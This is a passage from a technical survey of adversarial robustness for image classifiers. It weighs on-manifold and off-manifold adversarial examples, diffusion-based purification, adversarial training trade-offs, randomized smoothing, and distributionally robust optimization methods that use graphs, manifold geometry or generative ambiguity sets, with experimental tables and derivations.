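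Even 152 is less than a fifth of MNIST's 784 pixels. The manifold's location is much less certain than its low dimension, which affects every test of the second claim.

### Where ordinary attacks go

Stutz and colleagues tested the second claim in 2018 on two data sets. They made the first, FONTS, by taking the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them, so they knew its manifold exactly. The second, EMNIST, contains real handwritten characters, and they approximated its manifold around each test image by the flat subspace through that image and its 50 nearest neighbours.

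They attacked small convolutional networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss. Every pixel had to stay within 0.3 of its original value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack produced 4,377 adversarial images on FONTS and 3,837 on EMNIST, and they then looked for the closest point on the manifold to each one. On FONTS this was almost always the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the length of the whole perturbation, so the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. The EMNIST results were similar.

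However, random noise would have left the manifold at nearly the same angle. In 784 dimensions, a random direction has on average only $50/784\approx6\%$ of its squared length in a 50-dimensional subspace, so its distance from the subspace is about 97% of its length. On FONTS the share is smaller, because the search for the closest point could vary the letter's position and shape but not its font. The experiment therefore confirms that ordinary adversarial images lie off the manifold, but it doesn't show that they fool the classifier because they leave it.

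*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang et al., 2022) offers a reason why attacks might favour such directions. Its model assumes normally distributed data and uses the negative log-density as the loss. Moving a distance $\delta$ from the mean in a direction with variance $v$ raises this loss by $\delta^2/(2v)$. A move of 0.1 adds 0.005 if the variance is 1, but 0.5 if the variance is 0.01, and the increase grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. This loss measures how improbable an input is, so an adversary that maximises it is almost bound to leave the data. A classifier's loss need not behave this way.

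More recent tests estimate the manifold with a diffusion model, which learns the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy data. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) shows that for data on a flat subspace, the score has one part along the subspace and another pointing straight back to it. The size of the second part is the distance from the subspace divided by a noise variance. At a distance of 0.1, the size is 10 for a variance of 0.01 and 1,000 for a variance of 0.0001. Consistent with this, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports larger scores for images with stronger adversarial perturbations. Random static should have a similar effect here too.

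If adversarial perturbations lie off the manifold, a diffusion model should be able to remove them. In adversarial purification, the model adds noise to an image and then removes it before passing the result to the classifier. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that the model shrinks off-manifold perturbations and largely preserves those along the manifold. On CIFAR-10, the classifier correctly labeled 71.9% of attacked images after purification. But much of this accuracy came from the purifier's random noise, which the attacker could not predict. When the attack and the test used the same noise, accuracy under attack fell to 23.7%, although accuracy on clean images was still about 86%. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

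Liu and Wei's measurements suggest that the accuracy under attack was low because purification was incomplete, which is a simpler explanation than that most of the successful perturbations lay along the manifold. The purifier reduced small random perturbations to about 23% of their original length. From this shrinkage, Liu and Wei predicted an accuracy of 26%, close to the 23.7% they observed. Running the purifier for longer reduced the perturbations to 20% of their length and raised the accuracy to 35.3%. The low accuracy is therefore compatible with the second claim.

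### Errors on the manifold

A classifier can also fail on the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first released as *Adversarial Spheres*), using data whose manifold they knew exactly. The points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must decide which sphere a point is on. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

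The researchers next ran a gradient search that returned the point to its sphere after every step. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found misclassified points an average of 0.18 away, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The architecture was not the only cause of these errors. A simpler network that could represent a perfect classifier learned it from unlimited data, but with a million training points it still made errors that only a search could find.

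Gilmer and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every classifier. If it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the standard normal quantile function. With $n=500$, this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one error in ten million. Slightly more than doubling the distance therefore requires 100,000 times fewer errors.

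The spheres show that an accurate classifier can also fail on the manifold, but they are very different from images. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so only one direction leads off the manifold at each point, whereas images have hundreds or thousands of such directions. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors, and many estimates of the dimension of image manifolds are below 100.

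For real images, researchers have to search an approximate manifold. Stutz and colleagues trained a generative model for each class that turns a latent code of ten numbers into an image. Changing the code instead of the pixels produced meaningful changes, such as an 8 without its tail, and some of the new images fooled the classifier. These were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial images, and some, including an oddly shaped A, were probably not on the true manifold either.

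Xiao and colleagues went further and concluded that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. They approximated the manifold in two ways, and neither gives a clean comparison.

Their first attack also changes the latent code of a generative model. Against ordinarily trained networks, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.4%, compared with 5.4% for the usual pixel attack. But it was weaker than the pixel attack on MNIST, where it reduced accuracy to 10.7% compared with 3.9%, and very slightly weaker on ImageNet. It also has no limit on how much the pixels change, since a small change in the latent code can alter the image considerably.

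Their second attack limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation and confines it to the principal directions of the class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 12% when the attacker could use the 500 directions with the most variance, to 22% with the 500 with the least, and to 5.3% with all 3,072. But 500 is far more than the 10 or 20 dimensions that Salvatore and colleagues measured, so many of the supposedly on-manifold directions may lie off the manifold. For an adversarially trained network, the accuracies with 1,000 directions were 58.7% and 66.4%, but in the paper's text the lower figure is for the low-variance directions, which contradicts the paper's conclusion.

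The same perturbation can therefore count as on the manifold under one estimate and off it under another. A subspace through 50 neighbours excludes almost every image, while a generative model's manifold includes any image the model can produce. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards images that a classifier will misclassify. In plots of that classifier's internal features, these images cluster between their true class and the class the classifier mistakes them for. An image from a realistic generator may thus still fall in a gap between classes, although the plotted features came from the network the images were designed to fool.

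### Attackers and natural change

Whether off-manifold inputs occur depends on their source. Someone who uploads an image to a content filter can choose every pixel, and the filter has to handle the image whether or not a camera could have produced it. The third claim is therefore false for such an attacker, and the defender should worry about the off-manifold worst case.

Natural changes to images, such as those caused by light, weather and new equipment, are not chosen to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. Liu and Wei model the set of harmful directions around an image as a spherical cap, so a perturbation is harmful if enough of it points towards the centre of the cap. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the chance that a random perturbation has at least a tenth of its length in a given direction is about one in 70 million.

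One experiment tested the model on 1,000 images by gradually turning a perturbation from a random direction to an adversarial one. For most images, accuracy stayed high at first and then dropped abruptly. A small minority were so close to the decision boundary that random perturbations of the same size could also cause errors, so natural noise is a real risk for these images.

The spheres show the same contrast between searching and sampling, but all their errors are on the manifold. Errors were close to typical points, yet none of 20 million random draws was an error. An input can therefore lie on the manifold and be so improbable that natural change will practically never produce it. If there is no attacker, the probability of the worst case matters more than its distance from the manifold, which only partly indicates that probability.

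Natural change can also take data off the old manifold. A new scanner might add a faint band to every image that no training image had. The new images would be off-manifold, but the band would not be the most damaging one possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes a related distinction between the ordinary error rate and the robust one, which counts an input as an error if any allowed perturbation causes a misclassification. A low robust error rate is a stronger requirement because it covers a continuum of nearby points, many of which may not be natural data.

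Real attackers have limits too. Many cannot inspect the target, so they develop the attack on their own model and hope it transfers. According to *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), ordinary attacks drift off the manifold into regions where they exploit quirks of the attacker's model that other models often do not share. To help attacks transfer, the paper proposes suppressing the off-manifold part of the perturbation, and simple operations such as resizing the image can be enough to do this.

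An attacker can sometimes fool a model without leaving the manifold. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors of AI-made images by changing only the random noise from which Stable Diffusion, an image generator, starts. Every resulting image was therefore one the generator could have produced. For each of 1,000 prompts, they found six images that the detector classified as real, often after only about ten optimization steps. A defence that looked only for off-manifold perturbations would have missed all of them. Training on these images also helped the detectors recognize images from generators they had not seen.

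### What protection costs in accuracy

Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on clean images, as *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) notes in its review of the field. Xiao and colleagues' experiments also included on-manifold adversarial training, which makes it possible to ask whether the off-manifold inputs are responsible. These are the accuracies, in percent:

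| Data | Training | Clean images | Pixel attack | Latent-code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| | Pixel attacks | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| | Latent-code attacks | 98.6 | 2.1 | 96.8 |
| | Both | 98.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| | Pixel attacks | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| | Latent-code attacks | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| | Both | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 |
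| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| | Pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| | Latent-code attacks | 78.1 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| | Both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

Training on pixel attacks lowered clean accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on ImageNet, and barely changed it on MNIST. Training on latent-code attacks lowered it by nearly 13 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 3.4 on ImageNet. So off-manifold inputs are not the only cause of the lost accuracy. The quality of the generative model may explain part of the difference, since a poor one produces images that are neither realistic nor correctly labelled.

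The table also shows that neither kind of training protects much against the other kind of attack. Xiao and colleagues explain this with their Gaussian model. In that model, with a penalty of 50 on squared distance, adversarial training makes the data look as if their variance in each direction had changed. A variance of 1 appears to increase by 2%, whereas a variance of 0.01 appears to increase by 162%. Training therefore concentrates on directions where real data hardly vary. Xiao and colleagues observed the same pattern in the smallest variances of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

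Stutz and colleagues found more consistent benefits from staying on the manifold. On FONTS, where they could use the true manifold, on-manifold adversarial training clearly reduced the ordinary test error, especially with few training images. They argue that on-manifold errors are generalization errors, because the data distribution can produce them. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and smaller again on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, as the manifold became harder to approximate. The gain returned on both datasets when they replaced the generative model with known transformations, such as shifts and rotations chosen to raise the loss.

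They also found that, on FONTS, ordinary adversarial training reached the accuracy of normal training when given roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images. They attribute this to the network having to learn the adversarial noise patterns as well as the task. On this account the fourth claim is true for a fixed data set, but more data can remove the loss of accuracy. A developer who cannot collect more data has to choose a compromise between clean accuracy and robustness. TRADES, a popular training method that *SORA* (2026) describes, adds a penalty for the largest change in the model's predictions under an allowed perturbation. The weight on this penalty determines how much clean accuracy the developer gives up, and the method's inventors recommend a weight of 6 on CIFAR-10.

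The most striking recent figures come from Niazi and colleagues, who work with certificates instead of training. Randomized smoothing adds noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most common answer. If that answer is common enough, it provably stays the same for every image within a certain distance. The standard method adds equal noise to every pixel. Niazi and colleagues instead shape the noise like the variation among the image's 500 nearest neighbours. They measured the share of CelebA photographs for which a smile detector was both correct and certified:

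| Noise level $\sigma$ | Equal noise | Shaped noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 92% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 86% |

These numbers make guarding against off-manifold inputs look worse than it is. In the new method, $\sigma$ multiplies the neighbours' variation, so the same $\sigma$ does not give the same amount of noise in both methods. The test used only 100 images, and the classifier had not been trained on noisy images, which hurts the method that adds more noise. The 45% at the two highest levels probably means the classifier was giving nearly the same answer for every image.

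The standard certificate applies in all directions, whereas the new one covers no change outside the neighbours' subspace, however small. Within the subspace, the new certificate could extend too far. If all 100 noisy copies receive the same answer at $\sigma=1$, the certified region reaches 1.5 standard deviations of the neighbours' variation in each principal direction. Some neighbours of a smiling face may not be smiling, so the detector's answer could stay the same where the correct answer changes.

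### Valid bounds and useful penalties

Even if the worst case over the ball never happens, its loss is still an upper bound on the loss under every realistic distribution in the ball. But the bound may be too loose to be a good basis for choosing between models. Suppose model A has a worst-case loss of 0.2 over the realistic distributions and 0.9 over the whole ball, while model B has 0.3 and 0.5. DRO selects B because its loss over the whole ball is lower, even though A has the lower worst-case loss over the realistic distributions. B would be the right choice if an attacker could produce any distribution in the ball.

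The other defence is that guarding against unrealistic inputs can regularize a model. In linear models, it amounts to a norm penalty. If the data lie on a flat manifold and the transport cost is Euclidean, this penalty removes the model's sensitivity to off-manifold directions without changing any prediction on the data.

Salvatore and colleagues provide some evidence of what adversarial training does off the manifold for neural networks. For each of 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, they explored the set of all inputs that the network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. They started from random static and followed the gradient until the network's confidence reached 90%. For a standard network, the resulting images still looked like static, and their participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For the most robust networks, the ratio was about 250,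 although they had not been trained to reduce it, and a few of the images were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer.

The result supports the regularization defence, but two details weaken that support. First, the search starts from static, which varies in every direction, so a network that becomes confident after a tiny change will have a high measured dimension for that reason alone. The measure therefore partly reflects how easily the network is fooled. Second, the robust networks' remaining directions were barely closer to those of natural images than chance would predict. Adversarial training greatly reduced the range of meaningless inputs that the networks classify with confidence, but did little to align the remaining ones with the data manifold.

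## Ambiguity sets built to stay near the data

An ambiguity set can keep an adversary near the data manifold only if it encodes where the manifold is. Nobody knows this exactly for photographs or electricity records, so researchers have estimated it from the training data using graphs of neighbouring points, the directions a neural network responds to, and generative models.

### Moving weight between neighbours

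Liu and colleagues link each training point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and let probability move only along these links. They call the method geometric Wasserstein DRO (GDRO). Its distance is based on the least kinetic energy needed to turn the empirical weights into the new ones in one unit of time:

$$\mathrm{GW}^2(\hat P_N,P)=\inf_v\int_0^1\frac12\sum_{(i,j)}\kappa_{ij}\,v_{ij}^2\,dt .$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is the speed of the flow along the link between points $i$ and $j$, and $\kappa_{ij}$ is the current weight of the point that the flow leaves.

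Like a KL ball, GDRO's ambiguity set contains only reweightings of the data, so it never places mass between observations. Its worst cases therefore cannot leave the data manifold, but it also cannot prepare a model for new inputs. The graph makes it harder to concentrate weight on a few isolated points, which the adversary often does in a divergence ball. It also keeps the adversary from moving weight freely from correct predictions to wrong ones, so the proof that worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error no longer applies.

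The distance has no closed formula, so Liu and colleagues gave up on setting a radius in advance. Their algorithm starts from equal weights and follows the path of steepest ascent:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=\sum_{j\text{ linked to }i} w_{ij}\,\kappa_{ij}\Big[(\ell_i-\ell_j)+\beta(\log p_j-\log p_i)\Big],$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link. The first term moves weight towards higher losses, and the second, with a small $\beta$, spreads it out again. After a fixed time $T$, the algorithm stops the flow, takes a gradient step on the model using the new weights, and starts again.

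If the four observations in the running example are linked in a chain, 0–1–2–5, with every link strength equal to 1 and $\beta=0$, the weight on 5 initially grows at a rate of $0.25\times3=0.75$. The weight on 2 falls at a rate of 0.5 and the weight on 0 at 0.25, while 1 gains as much as it loses. After a step of length 0.1, the weights are 0.225, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.325, and the mean has risen from 2 to 2.275. Without the link between 2 and 5, the weight on 5 would stay at 0.25. That is good if 5 is an outlier, but a neglected group that forms a separate piece of the graph could not gain any weight either.

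The stopping time $T$ is a poor substitute for a radius. If $\beta=0$, doubling every loss doubles the speed of the flow, so the weights move farther in the same time $T$. If $\beta$ is positive and the graph is connected, the flow comes to rest only when $\ell_i-\beta\log p_i$ is the same at every point, which makes the weights proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\beta}$. These are the exponentially tilted weights of KL-DRO, so after a long enough run the weights no longer depend on the graph.

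Liu and colleagues show that the flow falls short of the true worst case at the distance it has reached by less than a share $e^{-CT}$ of the possible gain, where $C$ depends on the losses, $\beta$ and the number of points. The guarantee is weakest for short runs, where the graph matters most, because this share is then close to 1.

Their main simulation had 10,000 training points and a misleading input that rose with the outcome in 95% of the data and fell with it in the other 5%. They fitted linear models and tested them on groups in which the input fell with the outcome even more reliably. These are the root mean square errors, with the error in the fitted coefficients in the last column:

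| Method | Majority | Minority | Hardest test group | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.339 | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.423 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.339 | 0.877 | 0.894 | 0.424 |
| $\chi^2$ DRO | 0.411 | 0.744 | 0.757 | 0.367 |
| KL-DRO | 0.370 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.319 |
| GDRO | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.508 | 0.033 |

GDRO nearly recovered the true coefficients. When the researchers added errors to the outcomes of 20 points, KL-DRO's minority error rose to 0.879, almost the same as ERM's, while GDRO's rose only to 0.537.

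The method also did well on a version of MNIST in which a digit's colour predicted its label during training and the opposite label during testing. ERM classified 11.6% of the test images correctly, $\chi^2$ DRO 42.0% and GDRO 69.6%. A classifier that ignored colour could have reached about 80%, because the researchers had flipped a fifth of the labels at random.

The simulation was a favourable test, because the test data lay on the same manifold as the training data and a few training points already showed the reversed relationship. The results also depended on how many neighbours each point had in the graph. With 5 or 20, the coefficient error stayed below 0.04. With 100, the links connected the two groups so thoroughly that the error rose to 0.286, not much better than KL-DRO. This error could be measured only because the true coefficients were known, so a developer with real data would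 need another way to tell whether a graph is too dense.

A follow-up paper, *Geometry-Calibrated DRO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), argues that too much attention to noisy samples is probably a root cause of over-conservatism. Its method, GCDRO, is for regression and adds terms based on the data's geometry to the adversary's objective. Geometry can help because a mislabelled point usually has a much higher loss than its neighbours, whereas a point in a difficult group has neighbours that are difficult too. But if a faulty instrument spoiled all the measurements in one region, neighbouring points would have similar losses and the noise would look like a difficult group.

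The objective is related to the Helmholtz free energy in physics, which is energy minus temperature times entropy. An adversary that maximizes average loss plus $\beta$ times entropy is minimizing a free energy with the negative loss as its energy and $\beta$ as its temperature. KL-DRO can be described the same way, so this shared form can't be used to tell which points are noisy.

### Transport cost along the manifold

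Huang and Ding (2025), in *An Effective Manifold-Based Optimization Method for Distributionally Robust Classification*, do allow the adversary to create new points, provided they lie on the manifold $\mathcal M$. Their method, manifold-based Wasserstein DRO (MWDRO), measures the distance $d_{\mathcal M}$ between two points by the shortest path within the manifold. Strong duality holds on any such space, so the worst-case loss is

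$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda\varepsilon^2+\frac1N\sum_i\sup_{z\in\mathcal M}\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\,d_{\mathcal M}(z,z_i)^2\big]\right\}.$$

For the 350° arc whose tips nearly touch, using squared distance along the arc as the transport cost prevents mass from landing in the gap and requires a larger radius to move mass across it. Moving one of 100 observations from tip to tip takes a radius of 0.61 with this cost, compared with 0.017 with squared Euclidean cost.

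For images, the usefulness of the supremum over $\mathcal M$ depends on how well $\mathcal M$ is estimated. Huang and Ding estimate the directions along the manifold at each image from the network's encoder, which turns an image into a list of features. They train the encoder with two opposing objectives. The first is contrastive and trains the encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image, such as a cropped one and a rotated one, and different features to copies of different images. The second penalizes the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, which makes the features less sensitive to any change in the image.

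After this training, the features should respond only to changes that help distinguish one image from another. The singular vectors of the Jacobian are the possible directions of change, and the singular values measure how strongly the features respond to each. On CIFAR-10, the five largest singular values made up more than 95% of the total. Huang and Ding assume that the directions with large singular values run along the manifold, and they project the loss gradient onto these directions before each step of the adversary's search.

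They prove that the projected gradient is within $L\tau_0$ of the true gradient along the manifold, where $\tau_0$ is the cutoff for the singular values and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the features. However, the proof relies mostly on the assumption that the directions left after the projection follow the manifold. The ordinary gradient already consists of the singular vectors, each multiplied by its singular value, so the projection removes a part no longer than $L\tau_0$ whether or not that assumption holds. When the cutoff is small, the adversary therefore moves almost as it would without the projection, and only the encoder's training could keep it near the data.

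The contrastive objective also trains the encoder to ignore cropping and rotation, even though a slightly rotated photograph stays on the data manifold. The estimated directions therefore leave out some of the most natural ways to move along the manifold, and the adversary hardly explores them.

The algorithm makes two further approximations. It moves in straight lines instead of following the manifold's curves, and it uses the length of the path travelled instead of the length of the shortest path. Huang and Ding bound the effect of the second approximation. If $\lambda$ is 17 times the constant that limits the curvature of the loss along the manifold, the model's penalized worst-case loss is at most about 5.1 times the lowest achievable value, which is a loose guarantee. As in the method of Sinha and colleagues, the theory fixes $\lambda$ instead of the radius. In practice, the algorithm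 lowers $\lambda$ when the average move is shorter than the desired radius and raises it when longer, so the user can still control the radius approximately.

Huang and Ding compared the method with ordinary Wasserstein DRO, TRADES and PGD-AT, a standard form of adversarial training. These are the accuracies in percent on clean images and under AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks. The perturbation size was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories:

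| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein DRO | 83.1 | 41.4 | 28.5 | 6.1 |
| TRADES | 87.5 | 45.7 | 39.5 | 11.2 |
| PGD-AT | 85.4 | 43.1 | 40.2 | 12.4 |
| MWDRO, smaller radius | 88.5 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 10.7 |
| MWDRO, larger radius | 85.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 | 13.5 |

MWDRO's most impressive result, 55.4% accuracy on clean Tiny-ImageNet images, came with lower accuracy under attack than TRADES or PGD-AT. In a separate comparison with early stopping, MWDRO reached 41.4% on the same clean images, two points above the next-best method. Training took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary Wasserstein DRO, or about 1.1 times as long with early stopping.

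MWDRO also helped when some categories had far fewer images than others. On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest category had 100 times as many images as its smallest, adding MWDRO to a standard reweighting method raised accuracy from 34.0% to 46.7%. A DRO method designed for such imbalance reached 45.4%.

The attacks in the table change pixels freely, so the attacked images mostly lie off the manifold. An ambiguity set confined to the manifold contains hardly any of them, so the results do not test it directly. The Jacobian penalty is a simpler explanation for part of the gain, since it reduces the network's sensitivity to changes in every direction. On CIFAR-10, training with the two encoder objectives and no adversary gave 42.8% under AutoAttack, more than Wasserstein DRO. On CIFAR-100, the same training gave only 28.7%, compared with 47.5% for the full method, so the adversary's search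 does contribute there.

### Generative models as adversaries

A generative model offers a more direct way to stay near the data, because it learns to produce realistic examples. Michel and coauthors (2021) use a neural generative model as the adversary in parametric DRO (P-DRO). They train it to produce examples with high losses, while a KL constraint keeps it close to the data distribution. Because the model is smooth, it can less easily put all its weight on a few mislabelled points than an adversary not restricted to a parametric model. But the KL constraint still rules out mass where the data distribution has none, and solving the problem requires approximations that *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) calls crude.

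DRAGEN, which Ren and Majumdar introduced in 2022, places a Wasserstein ball in the latent space of a generative model instead. The model compresses each input to a short code, the adversary moves the code, and a decoder turns the result back into an input. If the decoder's output changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the code, moving the codes by an average of $\varepsilon$ moves the decoded inputs by at most $L\varepsilon$ on average. Without a limit on $L$, a small radius in latent space can still allow large changes to the input.

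The decoded data also differ from the original data before the adversary changes anything. In Wen and Yang's electricity experiment, each code had only two numbers, and the reconstructed training data were an average Wasserstein distance of 0.0103 from the originals. The mildest shift in that experiment was 0.0240. If the two distances are comparable, DRAGEN's reconstruction error was nearly half the size of that shift.

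Flow-based DRO (FlowDRO), by Xu and coauthors in 2024, trains a neural network to move data continuously from the original distribution to a worst-case one. The network can move any point, so it can also transform data outside the training set. However, with a squared Euclidean penalty, each point's best destination is the same as in the ordinary Wasserstein dual, so a sufficiently flexible flow would leave the data manifold whenever ordinary Wasserstein DRO does. A less flexible flow may stay closer to the manifold, but only because it cannot move points to their best destinations.

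### Diffusion models and the electricity test

Wen and Yang drop the distance between distributions altogether and limit the generator's own training loss. They first did this for diffusion models, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025). The February 2026 version, DRO with a generative ambiguity set (GAS-DRO), also covers variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode and decode data much as DRAGEN's model does. If $P_\theta$ is the distribution that a generator with parameters $\theta$ produces, the adversary solves

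$$\max_\theta\ E_{P_\theta}[\ell(x,Z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\theta,P_0)\le b,$$

where $P_0$ is the nominal distribution and $b$ is the budget. For a diffusion model, $J$ is the weighted average squared error in predicting the noise added to real data. For a VAE, it measures how badly the model reconstructs its inputs.

Training alternates between the generator and the predictor:

1. With the predictor fixed, update the generator to increase $E_{P_\theta}[\ell]-\mu J$, where $\mu$ is a multiplier.
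2. Raise $\mu$ if $J$ exceeds the budget and lower it otherwise, then repeat the first step several times.
3. Draw a data set from the generator, train the predictor on it, and return to the start.

In the first step, which resembles reinforcement learning, the generator produces examples and the algorithm makes those with high losses more probable. Wen and Yang use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips the objective to reduce the gain from moving the generator far from a reference model trained on the original data. To save time, they adjust only the last 15 of the diffusion model's 500 denoising steps.

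They prove that the error of the inner maximization decreases at rate $1/\sqrt K$ in the number of rounds $K$. The proof assumes that the first step always finds the best generator for the current $\mu$, which nobody can ensure for a neural network. If the inner maximization is accurate, the predictor converges to an approximately stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

The main experiment forecast the carbon intensity of electricity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour. Wen and Yang trained the same type of recurrent network with each method on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024. They then tested it on 14 sets of 312 sequences from other years in California and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. These are the mean squared errors, with training times in seconds:

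| Method | Average error | Worst test set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS-DRO, diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 |
| GAS-DRO, VAE | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 2,191 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 |
| Ordinary training with generated data added | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 |
| KL-DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 2,896 |
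| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 |

The diffusion version of GAS-DRO had the lowest average error, 29% below DRAGEN's and less than half of Wasserstein DRO's. The result does not depend on the diffusion model, since the VAE version did nearly as well on average and better on the worst test set. The VAE version also took about a quarter of the time.

Much of the improvement does not depend on a worst case either. Adding samples from an ordinary diffusion model to the training data reduced the average error from 0.0450 to 0.0271, more than 60% of GAS-DRO's total reduction. This also gave a lower average error than KL-DRO and Wasserstein DRO. GAS-DRO's further reduction to 0.0163 is still large, and it is better evidence for the ambiguity set than the comparison with ordinary training.

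Wen and Yang measured the Wasserstein distance from the training data to each test set. In 2025, they observed that all methods did better when this distance was smaller, but their figures do not consistently support this. The most distant set was Queensland in 2021, at 0.305, where GAS-DRO had an error of 0.0186. GAS-DRO's largest error, 0.0509, was on Queensland in 2023, at a distance of 0.203. Every other method in the 2026 comparison also had its largest error on that set. A radius based on these distances would therefore have been smaller for Queensland in 2023, where the errors were largest, than for Queensland in 2021.

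Wen and Yang set the budget to 0.015 because that value gave the best average performance on validation data, not because it matched a measured distance. Smaller budgets kept the generated data too close to the training data, and larger ones made the predictor guard against irrelevant distributions. Choosing a radius therefore remains a problem with this ambiguity set.

They also trained a very small classifier on 4,096 MNIST digits and tested it on MNIST and on USPS, a collection of digits from American mail. The VAE version of GAS-DRO classified 71.8% of the unaltered USPS images correctly, compared with 65.5% for Wasserstein DRO, 64.1% for DRAGEN and 60.2% for ordinary training. On ordinary MNIST images, KL-DRO was slightly more accurate than GAS-DRO (86.9% compared with 85.3%). The classifier's training also included small perturbations of the latent codes, so the comparison does not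 isolate the effect of the ambiguity set.

*3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) applies the diffusion set to provisioning computing capacity for large language models. Underestimating demand degrades the service, whereas overestimating it only wastes money, so the adversary maximizes the cost of the resulting decision instead of the forecasting error. In simulations, the method had better average and worst-case performance than the other DRO and data augmentation methods tested.

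### What the KL constraint allows

Wen and Yang argue that limiting the training loss keeps the generated distribution consistent with the data. Their formal reason is the bound

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_\theta)\le J(\theta,P_0)+R+C,$$

where $R$ measures how far fully noised data are from the pure noise at which the generator starts, and $C$ does not depend on $\theta$. The order of the arguments is the reverse of the one in KL-DRO, so $P_\theta$ may put mass where $P_0$ has none.

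But this order allows too much. Write $\rho$ for the limit on the KL divergence, take any distribution $Q$, however absurd, and mix a little of it into the nominal distribution:

$$P=e^{-\rho}P_0+(1-e^{-\rho})\,Q .$$

Every event has a probability under $P$ of at least $e^{-\rho}$ times its probability under $P_0$. The density ratio of $P_0$ to $P$ is therefore at most $e^\rho$, so the KL divergence, which is the average of the ratio's logarithm, is at most $\rho$. With $\rho=0.1$, the adversary may put 9.5% of the mass anywhere, so in a set of photographs, one image in eleven could be pure static.

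In the running example, placing this mass at 10 raises the mean from 2 to 2.76. If values up to 1,000 are possible, placing it at 1,000 raises the mean to about 97.

The adversary can place at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ of the probability outside the data. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives a short proof for an empirical nominal distribution. The constraint keeps the geometric mean of the $N$ observed weights at or above $e^{-\rho}/N$. Their arithmetic mean is at least as large, so the observations keep a total weight of at least $e^{-\rho}$.

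For score-based diffusion models, the limit on $J$ is no stricter than the KL bound that follows from it, at least when the weights in $J$ are those used in the proof. Even a perfect model cannot predict the added noise exactly, so the lowest possible $J$ is positive, and the relevant quantity is the excess over that minimum. If noise is added to two distributions in the same way, the original KL divergence between them equals the sum of the excess training loss and the divergence that remains after all the noise. Neither term is negative, so a model that reproduced the mixture $P$ perfectly would have an excess loss of at most $\rho$. A budget that allows this much excess loss would admit that model, even though it also generates static.

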